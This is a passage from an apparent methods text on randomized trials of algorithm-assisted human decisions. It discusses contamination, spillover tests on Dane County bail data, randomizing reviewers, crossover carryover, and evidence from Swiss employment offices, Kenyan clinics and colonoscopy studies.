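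A $\rho$ of 0.5 is large. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that in Dane County the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and that the recommendation tended to be harsher than the judge's decision. Since $\rho$ can't exceed the rate of disagreement, it was at most about 0.3 there. With the same $a$, the gap would be no more than six percentage points.

The capacity version reverses the sign. If the algorithm flags a share $\gamma$ of cases as high risk, a judge in the case-level trial sees flags in $\gamma/2$ of all cases, and a judge who always gets the score sees them in $\gamma$. Responsiveness is $b - a\gamma/2$ for the first judge and $b - a\gamma$ for the second, so the reviewer-level estimate minus the case-level estimate is $-a\rho\gamma/2$. The case-level trial exaggerates the effect because each judge sees only half as many flags and so stays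 more responsive to them. The same is true of the low trust version, with the algorithm's error rate $\theta$ in place of $\gamma$.

In the table below, $b$, $a$ and $\rho$ have the same values as before, the algorithm flags 60% of cases, and 40% of its predictions are wrong.

| What responsiveness depends on | Responsiveness, case-level trial | Responsiveness, full rollout | Effect in case-level trial | Effect at full rollout |
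|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with the score | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Share of cases with a flag | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Share of cases with an observed error | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

So a researcher who knows that reviewers adapt to exposure still doesn't know whether the trial overstates or understates the effect. The evidence about overload doesn't settle this either. Raji and Liu note that in some studies, overloaded people rely on algorithms more, because following a recommendation is less work than thinking through the case. If so, more flags would raise responsiveness, and the case-level trial would again understate the effect.

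### From changed decisions to correct ones

Raji and Liu's formulas describe how often decisions change, but an agency usually cares more about how often decisions are right. Wang and Baiocchi extend the analysis to correct decisions. If an algorithm is right with probability $\mu$, and reviewers are equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, then each extra percentage point of agreement adds $2\mu - 1$ percentage points of correct decisions. That is 0.8 points for an algorithm that is right 90% of the time and 0.08 points for one that is right 54% of the time.

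They work out the error of a case-level trial for three kinds of reviewer, assuming in each that past exposure has no effect on decisions made without the algorithm. Let $p$ be the exposure share, and let $\beta$ be the change in agreement as a reviewer's remembered exposure goes from none to complete. In a long trial, the estimated gain in correct decisions differs from the full-rollout gain by the following amounts:

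- for reviewers who come to defer more and more to the algorithm, $-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\,\beta$;
- for reviewers who grow tired of its mistakes, $-(1-p)(2\mu-1)(1-\mu)\,\beta$, where $\beta$ is negative and the error is therefore positive;
- for reviewers who learn when to trust it, $-(1-p)\,\beta$.

Suppose an office shows an algorithm's decision on half its claims, the algorithm is right 90% of the time, and $\beta$ has a magnitude of 0.1. If reviewers' deference grows, the trial understates the gain in correct decisions by 4 percentage points. If reviewers learn when to trust the algorithm, the trial understates the gain by 5 points, however accurate the algorithm is. Fatigue makes the trial overstate the gain, but only by 0.4 points, because an algorithm that is rarely wrong causes little fatigue. Among algorithms that do better than chance, the trial's error from fatigue is largest when the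 algorithm is right 75% of the time.

These errors are for a long trial and would be smaller in a short one. Wang and Baiocchi assume that recent cases count for more than old ones in the reviewer's memory. If each case counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it, a reviewer's average error over 10 cases is about 35% of the long-run error, and over 1,000 claims, as in the benefits office, it is 99%. The same design could therefore show little contamination in a laboratory trial that takes an afternoon and a lot in an agency over several months.

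The formulas also all contain $1-p$. The error shrinks as the exposure share approaches 1, because reviewers then decide the treated cases almost as they would under full rollout.

### Imaginary judges in Dane County

Raji and Liu illustrate their model with first-year data from Dane County, which cover 1,891 hearings before one judge. They reassigned these hearings to two or three hypothetical judges, keeping each hearing in its original arm. With two judges, they compared splitting the score cases evenly with giving them all to one judge. With three, they compared equal shares of the score cases with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Under the uneven split, the first judge saw the score in about 90% of that judge's own cases. When the model had a judge follow the recommendation, they replaced the real decision with the recommended one, and otherwise they kept the real decision.

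The measured effect of the score on decisions was largest when one judge had all the score cases. Changing the split changed the estimate by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The data included only 154 non-white women, so the estimate for them was already uncertain, and a tenfold change in a small, noisy estimate can be modest in absolute terms.

The researchers also varied the score at which the algorithm recommends detention. The main text reports a smaller measured effect when the threshold is low and the algorithm flags more people, but the appendix describes the effect as larger. Either result is consistent with the model, because a lower threshold produces more flags, which reduces responsiveness, but also more disagreements in which the algorithm's recommendation is the harsher one, which raises $\rho$.

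The simulated judges followed the model by construction, so the runs are not evidence that real judges behave as it describes. Raji and Liu present the runs as a numerical illustration and draw no statistical conclusions from them. They also point out that they had to treat the judge's actual decisions as decisions made without the score, although the judge had seen the score in half the cases.

The simulation also assumed an extreme response to the score. In its straight-line version, a judge who always sees the score always follows it, so a judge who sees it half the time follows it in at least half of the cases where he would otherwise disagree. Averaged over days, the real judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 65.9% of cases without the score and 70.1% with it. If he would have disagreed in 34.1% of cases and the score reduced that by 4.2 points, his responsiveness was about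 0.12, a quarter of the lowest value the simulation allows at that exposure.

In the simulation, the number of correct decisions barely changed, typically by about a tenth as much as the decisions themselves. Raji and Liu calculate that the recommendation was right about 54% of the time, and for an algorithm that weak, Wang and Baiocchi's factor of $2\mu - 1$ implies roughly that ratio.

### The dispute over the spillover test

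Imai and colleagues had checked the same data for interference by testing whether the judge's decisions on one hearing date depended on the share of cases in the score arm on the previous date. There were 274 dates with about seven cases each. Using every second date, they regressed the severity of bail on the case's own arm and the previous date's share of score cases. They then redrew the arms on the dates in between by coin toss, many times, and recalculated the result each time. The link was at least as strong as the real one in about 71% of the redraws, so they found no sign of spillover.

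Raji and Liu reply that a test like this can't detect the interference in their model, where responsiveness depends on the judge's average exposure over all past cases. That average settles near one half within a few hundred cases and stays there, both in the actual trial and in every redrawn version. Suppose the judge has heard 200 cases, and then hears seven in one day, all with the score instead of half of them. His average exposure rises by less than two percentage points. With $a = 0.4$, his responsiveness rises by 0.007, which no test on 1,891 cases could detect.

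They are right that when everyone in a trial has the same exposure share throughout, the data can't show what a different share would do. But their argument assumes that a judge's memory gives every past case equal weight. If recent cases matter more, as in Wang and Baiocchi's version, a day with many printouts could change the next day's decisions, and the test had some chance of detecting this.

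Even then, the chance of detecting an effect was small. Imai and colleagues simulated the test's power and advise caution about its result. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if going from no score cases to all score cases on the previous date multiplied the odds of harsher bail by at least 2.72. About a quarter of people in this trial got cash bail, and an odds ratio of that size would raise that to nearly half. The share of score cases did not swing that far on an ordinary day. With seven cases a day, it would typically vary by about 19 percentage points, so the test could reliably detect an effect only if a swing of that size changed the next day's odds of harsher bail by at least about a fifth.

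The test has other limits. Imai and colleagues didn't know the order of hearings within a date, so they could not check whether one case influenced the next in the same afternoon, when the judge's memory is likely to be freshest. The test also measures changes in average severity, but a judge who relies more on the score becomes stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and those changes largely cancel out. In Raji and Liu's model, exposure affects only cases in which the judge sees the score, so including the other half of the cases weakens the signal further.

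The test therefore makes it unlikely that there is a strong push towards harsher or more lenient bail from one hearing date to the next, but it provides almost no evidence about reliance that builds up over months. Raji and Liu, for their part, have shown that the data are compatible with their model, which falls far short of showing that the model is true.

Raji and Liu offer one piece of real evidence, though they call it far from conclusive. On days when a larger share of cases had the score, the judge agreed with the recommendation more often in those cases (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in cases without the score (−0.18). The share was also correlated with the next day's agreement in score cases, at 0.24. The same-day figures may partly reflect how the calculation treats days on which every case had the score or none did. If it counted agreement as zero for whichever kind of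 case was missing, that alone would push the two correlations in these directions. It wouldn't obviously explain the next-day figure, which would be hard to attribute to chance over 274 days.

That next-day correlation is also somewhat at odds with Raji and Liu's reply. If yesterday's exposure changes today's reliance, the judge's memory is short and a day-by-day test can find the effect. The test would have to measure agreement with the recommendation instead of severity, and use only the cases with the score. The data are public, so anyone can run it.

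### How large contamination is

Few trials measure contamination. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 dealt in some way with how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm repeatedly. Estimates from the other 223 could be too large or too small by an unknown amount.

In the straight-line exposure version of the model, the full-rollout effect is $\rho(b+a)$, and a case-level trial with half the cases treated estimates $\rho(b + a/2)$. The first is less than twice the second as long as the baseline $b$ is positive. In Dane County, the score raised agreement by 4.2 points on the daily averages, so full rollout would raise it by less than 8.4 points. If the recommendation is right 54% of the time, that would add less than 0.7 points of correct decisions. Shifting reliance of this form therefore can't explain why the trial found no benefit.

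Raji and Liu also describe an all-or-nothing judge, who ignores the score until exposure passes some threshold and then always follows it. A trial that keeps exposure just below the threshold finds no effect, even though full rollout would change every decision on which the judge and the score disagree. Real judges are unlikely to change so abruptly, but a trial with a single exposure share can't rule this out.

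The limit doesn't cover learning either. The judge's 65.9% agreement without a printout may already include cases in which he had guessed the score. If he was learning to guess scores, agreement without a printout should have risen over the thirty months of the trial. It should also be higher than in hearings from before the trial, for which staff could calculate the score from old records.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer trial of the same score that is better suited to studying contamination. It took place in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision on release from paper files, without a live hearing. Researchers assigned each defendant to one arm for all arrests, which rules out leaks through printouts from an earlier arrest. The judge can still learn the rule and look up the criminal history online, which the procedure allows in both arms. But because the researchers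 can see everything the judge saw, they could check how closely decisions made without the score follow the score the judge was not given.

Contamination can also come from outside the trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how access to a language model changes people's performance on a task. The interviewees worried about participants sharing strategies and about control participants using a language model on their own. One said that in a drug trial, by contrast, control patients usually have no way to get the drug. The interviewees also described a trade-off, because longer and more realistic studies leave more room for both problems. The interviews produced no estimate of how large either problem is.

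The benefits office has the same weakness. A reviewer who has to record a decision before seeing the algorithm's could paste the claim into a public chatbot first. The interviewees' remedies include blocking websites, providing restricted laptops, monitoring what people use, and letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

Some of them use the monitoring and the amnesty to exclude data. This departs from intention to treat and could bias the comparison, because reviewers probably turn to a chatbot on harder claims. The office would do better to keep those claims and use the admissions to estimate the leak. If reviewers admit to consulting a chatbot on 15% of own-decision-first claims, and those claims have the same error rate as algorithm-first claims, then $d = 0.15$. A true gain of 2 points would appear in the trial as 1.7, and the office could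 correct for the difference.

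## Randomizing reviewers

The benefits office could assign each reviewer one form of review for the whole trial, so that reviewers don't carry habits from one form to the other. Ten reviewers would always see the algorithm's decision first, and ten would always record their own decision first.

### Pairing reviewers and dealing out claims

This trial needs two random draws, one that puts reviewers into arms and one that gives claims to reviewers.

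With only 20 reviewers, randomization can easily produce unbalanced arms. Suppose last year's audits put the best reviewer's error rate at 6.2% and the worst reviewer's at 13.8%, with the others evenly spaced between them. If the office assigned ten reviewers to each arm at random, then even before anyone changed how they worked, the two groups' average error rates would typically differ by about one percentage point, half the size of the effect the office wants to measure.

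The office can do better by *stratifying*, or sorting reviewers into similar groups and randomizing within each group. It could rank the 20 by past error rate, pair each reviewer with a neighbour in the ranking, and toss a coin for each pair. Neighbours differ by 0.4 points, so the arms' average past error rates would differ by at most 0.4 points, and typically by about 0.13. The real gain would be smaller, because a year of audits measures a person's error rate imperfectly. In an office with part-time staff, the reviewers in a pair should also have similar caseloads, or one arm could end up with far more claims.

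The software then gives each claim to a random reviewer among those on duty, regardless of arm. If six of the nine reviewers on duty one day belong to the same arm, that arm gets about two thirds of the day's claims, so the office should compare the arms within each day.

This second draw matters because the whole office knows each reviewer's arm for months, so anyone who can choose a claim's reviewer can choose its arm. Suppose again that hard claims go wrong 30% of the time and easy ones 5% of the time, whatever the form of review. A supervisor thinks that people who decide first take more care and sends them more of the hard claims, so that 25% of their claims are hard, compared with 15% in the other arm. The error rates would then be 11.25% and 8.75%. The 2.5-point gap comes entirely from how the supervisor assigned the claims, and it would more than cancel a true gain of two points.

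Reviewers can undo a random distribution by swapping claims. The safest response is to analyze by intention to treat, counting each claim in the arm of the reviewer who first received it. If 5% of the claims in each arm end up under the other arm's procedure, a true gain of 2 points will appear as 1.8.

Departures are harder to correct for. Suppose the ten reviewers in the own-decision-first arm would average a 10% error rate under either form of review. Two of them, each with an error rate of 13%, resign because they dislike having their first decisions on record. The other eight average 9.25%, so the arm's error rate falls by 0.75 percentage points although nobody decides claims any better. The office can report who left each arm and how they had been performing, but it can't recover the decisions they would have made. Before the draw, it can at least identify and exclude reviewers who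 are about to leave or are unwilling to take part.

### Swiss caseworkers who ignored the predictions

Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, randomized caseworkers within 21 Swiss employment offices. They excluded caseworkers who were about to retire, were on long sick leave or had refused to take part. In each office, they then randomly gave about half of the rest access to a statistical system, for a total of 146 caseworkers with access and 137 without. For each jobseeker, the system predicted how many months of stable employment they would have in the next year with each type of programme, such as a language course or computer training, or with no programme for now. Caseworkers remained free to choose any option.

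The researchers also considered randomizing offices or jobseekers. They had too few offices for the first option. If they had randomized jobseekers, caseworkers would have had predictions for only some of their clients, and would presumably have extrapolated from those clients to the rest or used the system less.

The researchers did not control which caseworker each new client got. Office managers could have sent difficult clients to caseworkers with the system, or spared those caseworkers because the trial already took up their time. The researchers therefore separated the 22,758 jobseekers who were already registered at the start from the 12,632 who registered later. Managers had little chance to steer the earlier group, since its members already had caseworkers when the draw took place a few weeks before the start. In both groups, the jobseekers in the two arms had similar recorded characteristics,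 except at two offices in Geneva, where someone had apparently reassigned caseworkers after the draw. The researchers analysed Geneva separately.

Jobseekers also changed caseworkers. Many offices reassign them after six or eight months to bring new ideas to the search, so those who moved were people who had trouble finding work. In total, 2,263 jobseekers moved to a caseworker with a different status in the trial. Behncke and colleagues counted them in the arm of their first caseworker, then repeated the analysis without them, and the results barely changed.

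The caseworkers mostly ignored the system. They looked at the predictions for 37% of the jobseekers in the treatment arm, and 21 of the 142 caseworkers who had clients never looked. Caseworkers with access chose the system's top-ranked option within 90 days for 12% of jobseekers. The researchers also calculated predictions for the control arm but kept them hidden, and the control caseworkers' choices matched the top-ranked option for 12% of jobseekers too. The 12% in the treatment arm therefore doesn't show that caseworkers were following the predictions.

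Contamination probably does not explain this null result, because the control caseworkers' choices followed a very different pattern from the system's recommendations. The treated caseworkers had not already agreed with the system either. Behncke and colleagues conclude that the treated caseworkers were either overconfident in their own judgment or unwilling to follow a tool that might later limit their discretion. Randomizing caseworkers protected the comparison but could not ensure that they used the system.

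### An AI consultation tool in Kenyan clinics

Two studies of a more widely used tool took place at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training but is not a doctor. The tool, AI Consult, uses a large language model to check what the officer types into the patient's record. It shows a green mark if it detects no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

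Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the rollout of an AI tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The draw was equivalent to tossing a coin within pairs of colleagues at the same clinic. Some clinicians left before the rollout began, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved the tool rated a sample of the records. After the clinics began actively coaching clinicians to use the tool, those with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

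The ratings deserve some caution. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters also saw only written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. In follow-up calls, which only about 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

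The study gives direct evidence that clinicians learn from such a tool. At the start, the tool's first response was red in at least one category in 45% of the AI group's visits, and by the end this had fallen to 35%. The researchers also ran the tool for the other clinicians without showing them its responses, and their figure stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool were therefore avoiding some problems before the tool flagged them, though some may only have learned to write notes that it wouldn't flag. If the researchers had randomized patients instead, the same clinicians would have applied what they learned to patients in the control arm.

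The later study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it. Each officer was a cluster, and patients belonged to the arm of the officer who saw them. The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing the patient's arm.

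Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. As in the earlier study, expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the records of officers who had the tool.

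The raw odds of treatment failure were about 8% higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower. A likely reason for the difference is that patients were spread unevenly over clinics. The researchers did not distribute patients among officers, and they drew the officers in blocks of four to eight from the whole network. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 9% of those in the control arm, while another supplied 2% and 13%. If clinics differ in how often treatment fails, the raw figures partly reflect those differences. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it relies on a statistical model to correct an imbalance that pairing officers within clinics would have partly prevented.

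The control officers had probably also used the tool before. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that in 2024 all 16 clinics used an earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, and that its use grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. The rollout that Korom and colleagues studied ended on 18 April 2025, and the later trial began enrolling patients on 22 April. If that trial randomized officers without regard to their earlier assignment, about half of those who had just spent weeks with the tool would have entered the control arm. Any skill they kept would make the tool look less useful.

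### Conversation and a shared queue

Randomizing reviewers does not stop them from influencing each other. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, officers worked in separate consulting rooms, and only those in the AI arm could open the tool with their login. But officers from both arms shared a clinic, and the researchers acknowledge that the officers may have exchanged ideas about treatment, which would shrink the measured difference. In addition, 306 visits involved more than one officer, for reasons such as shift changes or patients' preferences. A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. The researchers excluded 254 visits whose arm had become unclear. Korom and colleagues likewise excluded 1,166 visits that clinicians from both groups had handled, mostly at shift changes. One clinician in their survey said that better notes had had "a ripple effect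 on non users of AI".

In the benefits office, a reviewer who must decide before seeing the algorithm's output could ask a colleague in the other arm what the algorithm usually outputs for similar claims. The office could restrict each login to one form of review and ask reviewers to record their consultations, so that it at least knows how common they are. If they are frequent, the office would need to randomize a larger unit, such as a site.

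Reviewers who share a queue also affect each other without speaking. Suppose algorithm-first review takes 48 minutes per claim, so a reviewer decides 10 in an eight-hour day, and own-decision-first review takes 20% longer. With ten reviewers in each arm, the office decides about 183 claims a day. If 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 17 a day, but it would grow by 33 a day if all reviewers used own-decision-first review. Both arms work under the same backlog during the trial, so comparing them can't show how the backlog affects decisions. If people hurry when claims pile up, the trial would miss part of the harm from the slower procedure.

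Something like this may have happened in Kenya. In the study by Korom and colleagues, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. The median clinician with the tool handled 395 visits, compared with 428 for those without it. Slower clinicians may have taken fewer patients from a shared waiting room while their colleagues saw the rest, although the clinics also differed in how busy they were. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both arms, so this was probably a much smaller problem there.

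### When only one arm has reviewers

In a trial comparing human review with automation, all the reviewers work in one arm, so randomizing them has no benefit. The software instead assigns claims to the arms at random, so how the reviewers then divide their claims among themselves can't bias the comparison.

The grouping of claims by reviewer affects the margin of error. Claims that one reviewer decides share that reviewer's carefulness, so they form a cluster. Claims that the algorithm decides alone don't form clusters in this sense, since a fixed program treats each one separately. Statisticians call a trial with clusters in only some arms *partially clustered*. The auto-loan trial that Jansen and colleagues analysed had this structure.

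Let the algorithm decide $n_A$ claims alone, with error rate $p_A$, and let $k$ reviewers decide $n_R$ claims in equal shares, with average error rate $p_R$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the reviewers' individual error rates, the variance of the measured difference is approximately

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_R(1-p_R)}{n_R} + \frac{s^2}{k}.$$

Suppose the algorithm alone gets 11% of 10,000 claims wrong, and the 20 reviewers get 10% of another 10,000 wrong. The reviewers' individual error rates vary as much as they did in last year's audits, which makes $s$ about 2.4 points. An analyst who treats all the claims as independent leaves out the last term and reports a gain of one point, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 1.85. With the last term, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.3, so the office can no longer rule out that review makes no difference. The office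 could shrink that term by adding reviewers, but not by adding claims.

The right interval depends on who will review claims after the trial. If the same 20 people will stay, their differences are a fixed feature of the office, and the narrower interval is appropriate. If staff will turn over, or another office will use the result, these 20 are a sample of the people who might do the work, and the wider interval is appropriate.

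### Giving reviewers different exposure shares

A *two-level design* randomizes both reviewers and cases. The office first randomly assigns each reviewer an exposure share, for example 0%, 50% or 100%. The software then randomizes each reviewer's claims individually, so a reviewer with a 50% share decides about half of them under each form of review.

The idea comes from general research on interference. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes it as the approach of Hudgens and Halloran (2008), who assumed partial interference, meaning that people can affect others in their own group, such as a village or household, but not people in other groups. For example, a vaccine also protects the neighbours of the person who gets it, so researchers could vaccinate 40% of people in some villages and 80% in others, then compare infections among unvaccinated people in both. In a trial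 of human review, the group is one reviewer's caseload.

Let $\bar Y(z, p)$ be the average outcome of claims with assignment $z$ when their reviewer's exposure share is $p$. As before, $z$ is 1 for own-decision-first review and 0 for algorithm-first review. The *direct effect* at share $p$ is the difference between the two kinds of claim for reviewers who have that share:

$$\text{Direct}(p) = \bar Y(1, p) - \bar Y(0, p).$$

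The *spillover effect* is what a change in exposure share does to claims whose own assignment stays the same. For algorithm-first claims, the effect of raising the share from 0 to $p$ is $\bar Y(0,p) - \bar Y(0,0)$. For own-decision-first claims, the effect of raising it from $p$ to 1 is $\bar Y(1,1) - \bar Y(1,p)$. Added together, the three differences give the full-rollout effect:

$$\tau = \bar Y(1,1) - \bar Y(0,0) = \text{Direct}(p) + \bigl[\bar Y(0,p) - \bar Y(0,0)\bigr] + \bigl[\bar Y(1,1) - \bar Y(1,p)\bigr].$$

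Hudgens and Halloran also define an *overall effect*, which compares the average outcome of all cases in a group at one share with the average at another. *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2021) calls it the effect that usually interests policy-makers most. The full-rollout effect is the overall effect of a 100% share compared with a 0% share.

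Suppose the benefits office gives six reviewers a share of 0%, eight a share of 50% and six a share of 100%, and each decides 1,000 claims. Habits carry over in both directions, and the auditors find these errors:

| Exposure share | Reviewers | Wrong, algorithm-first claims | Wrong, own-decision-first claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 600 of 6,000 (10.0%) | none assigned |
| 50% | 8 | 380 of 4,000 (9.5%) | 340 of 4,000 (8.5%) |
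| 100% | 6 | none assigned | 480 of 6,000 (8.0%) |

The direct effect at a share of 50% is $8.5 - 9.5 = -1.0$ points, which is all that a case-level trial would measure. The spillover effect on algorithm-first claims is $9.5 - 10.0 = -0.5$ points, because reviewers who sometimes decide first carry some of that habit over to their other claims. The spillover effect on own-decision-first claims is $8.0 - 8.5 = -0.5$ points, because reviewers become more careful once they no longer alternate. The three effects add up to the full-rollout effect of $-2.0$ points. Each spillover is a quarter of the full effect, so $c$ and $d$, the leakage that a case-level trial could not measure, are both 0.25.

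The office can estimate the full-rollout effect from just the reviewers with shares of 0% and 100%. The middle group is useful for other questions, such as whether a cheaper case-level trial would have given the right answer, or what would happen if the office used own-decision-first review for only half its claims. It would also expose an all-or-nothing reviewer whose threshold lies above 50%. Baird and colleagues (2018) show that measuring spillovers in these trials, which they call randomized saturation designs, reduces the power to detect the average effect.

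An office with 20 reviewers is probably too small for this design. If the office drew the groups without stratifying, two groups of six reviewers would typically differ by about 1.4 points by chance, nearly three times the spillover in the example. Even if stratifying removed those differences, chance variation in the claims would typically move the estimated spillover on algorithm-first claims by 0.6 points. The design suits an agency with hundreds of reviewers better. Raji and Liu note that researchers have used two-level designs elsewhere, for instance by varying the proportion of jobseekers in a labour market who get help, but have rarely applied them to decisions people make with an algorithm.

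## Carryover of trust and skill between arms

The benefits office could have all 20 reviewers work under both forms of review, one after the other, instead of splitting them into two permanent groups. For 50 days, ten reviewers would record their own decision before seeing the algorithm's, and for the next 50 they would see the algorithm's decision first. The other ten would do the same in reverse order. Statisticians call this a *two-period crossover*. Each reviewer's claims are split equally between the arms, so the differences between reviewers that cause trouble in a small office cancel out. Reviewers also don't have to switch arms from one claim to the next.

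The weakness of switching reviewers between arms is *carryover*, an effect of an earlier assignment that persists after the assignment changes.

### Half of the leftover

Let $\mu$ be the average error rate under algorithm-first review in the first period, and let $\tau$ be the effect of own-decision-first review. Let $\pi$ be any change over time that affects everyone, such as a run of harder claims in the second half. Suppose that own-decision-first review leaves an effect $\lambda$ behind in the algorithm-first period that follows it. The expected error rates are:

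| Order of the two periods | First 50 days | Second 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Own-decision-first, then algorithm-first | $\mu + \tau$ | $\mu + \pi + \lambda$ |
| Algorithm-first, then own-decision-first | $\mu$ | $\mu + \pi + \tau$ |

In each row, the office subtracts the algorithm-first rate from the own-decision-first rate. The top row gives $\tau - \pi - \lambda$, the bottom row gives $\tau + \pi$, and the average of the two is

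$$\frac{(\tau - \pi - \lambda) + (\tau + \pi)}{2} = \tau - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

Averaging the two groups' differences between arms cancels the change over time, because the groups go through the arms in opposite orders. Trust or skill carried over from one arm affects only one of the two differences, so half of its effect remains in the estimate.

Suppose reviewers keep the habit of thinking first after the switch, and it lowers their error rate by half a point, so $\lambda = -0.5$. With 5,000 claims in each cell of the table, the first group makes 400 errors (8%) and then 475 (9.5%), and the second makes 500 (10%) and then 400 (8%). The two differences are −1.5 and −2.0 points, so the office would report their average, a gain of 1.75 points, when the true gain is 2.

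A leftover benefit therefore makes the treatment look weaker than it is, while a lost skill makes it look stronger. Another office might test whether to show its algorithm at all, and find that showing it cuts errors from 10% to 8%. Suppose that reviewers who have relied on the algorithm for 50 days then make errors on 11% of claims when working alone. Here $\lambda$ is +1, and the estimated gain is 2.5 points instead of 2, because the estimate includes half of the harm to reviewers' unaided work as a benefit of the algorithm.

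The office could estimate $\lambda$ by adding each group's two error rates and comparing the totals, which differ by exactly $\lambda$. But this again compares different people. With ten reviewers in each group, the estimate would typically be off by more than two points, making it too imprecise to detect a $\lambda$ of half a point.

A third period helps measure carryover if the carryover is gone by then. One group would work own-decision-first for one period and then algorithm-first for two, and the other would work algorithm-first for one period and then own-decision-first for two. Carryover in the first group would make its second period differ from its third, and the other group would show how much of that difference is due to time. Each reviewer again serves as his or her own comparison. If the carryover lasts undiminished through the third period, it lowers the error rate equally in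 the second and third periods, and the office will measure a carryover of zero.

### Washout and the things that don't wash out

A *washout* is a gap, or a set of discarded cases, meant to let carryover wear off before measurement resumes. It works for states that fade on their own, such as alertness or irritation after a string of false alarms.

An effect of this kind appears in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. When a program marked possible polyps on the screen, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of patients in the day's first three procedures, but only 39.9% in the fourth to seventh. Without the program, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%. The researchers suspected that endoscopists tire of the alerts. If so, a night's rest seems to be a long enough washout, because fatigue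 that built up over weeks would have lowered the morning figures too. Patients were not randomly assigned to a place in the day's schedule, so differences between morning and afternoon patients may account for some of the drop.

Other effects don't wear off on their own. A reviewer who has learned to spot a certain kind of fraudulent claim can still do it a month later. A lost skill may come back, but probably through practice rather than waiting. A settled opinion of the algorithm changes when the reviewer sees new evidence about it, and the reviewer sees none during a gap without the algorithm.

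The benefits office can't stop work between periods, so during the washout reviewers would decide claims under the new arm, and the office would leave those claims out of the analysis. The table shows the bias that would remain if the leftover were one point on the day of the switch and then halved at regular intervals. Each entry is half the average leftover over the days included in the analysis.

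| The leftover halves every | No washout | 5 days discarded | 20 days discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.03 points | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 days | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 50 days | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the carryover fades within days, 50-day periods dilute it so much that a washout hardly matters. If it fades over months, discarding 20 days excludes 4,000 of the office's 20,000 claims and removes only about a seventh of the bias. A washout is most useful when the carryover lasts somewhere between these extremes, but the office can't know beforehand whether it will.

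### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which examined how well endoscopists at four Polish centres worked without AI once they had become used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months or so before their centres introduced a polyp-marking program, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the program (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

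The centres were still using the program in that second stretch, as part of a randomized trial of AI in cancer screening that assigned patients by examination date. The equipment automatically switched the program on for some days and off for others. The patients in the study came for diagnosis rather than screening, and they got whatever setting was in place that day. About half of the diagnostic colonoscopies after the program was introduced (734 of 1,382) had AI, so the "after" group consists of colonoscopies done on AI-free days scattered among AI days.

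The random draw of days therefore protects the comparison between AI days and AI-free days in the same winter. The six-point fall comes from comparing autumn with winter, which the draw does not protect.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, writes that it is unclear whether every patient in the later group was randomized. The automatic switch partly resolves this, since it applied to diagnostic patients too, but the earlier group was never randomized. Zhou's larger worry is that the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were younger and more often male, differences that push the detection rate in opposite directions. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the odds ratio (from 0.70 to 0.69), so the recorded differences don't explain the fall. Unrecorded ones might, especially as the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of patients. The researchers also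 had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped distinguish hurried examinations from inattentive ones.

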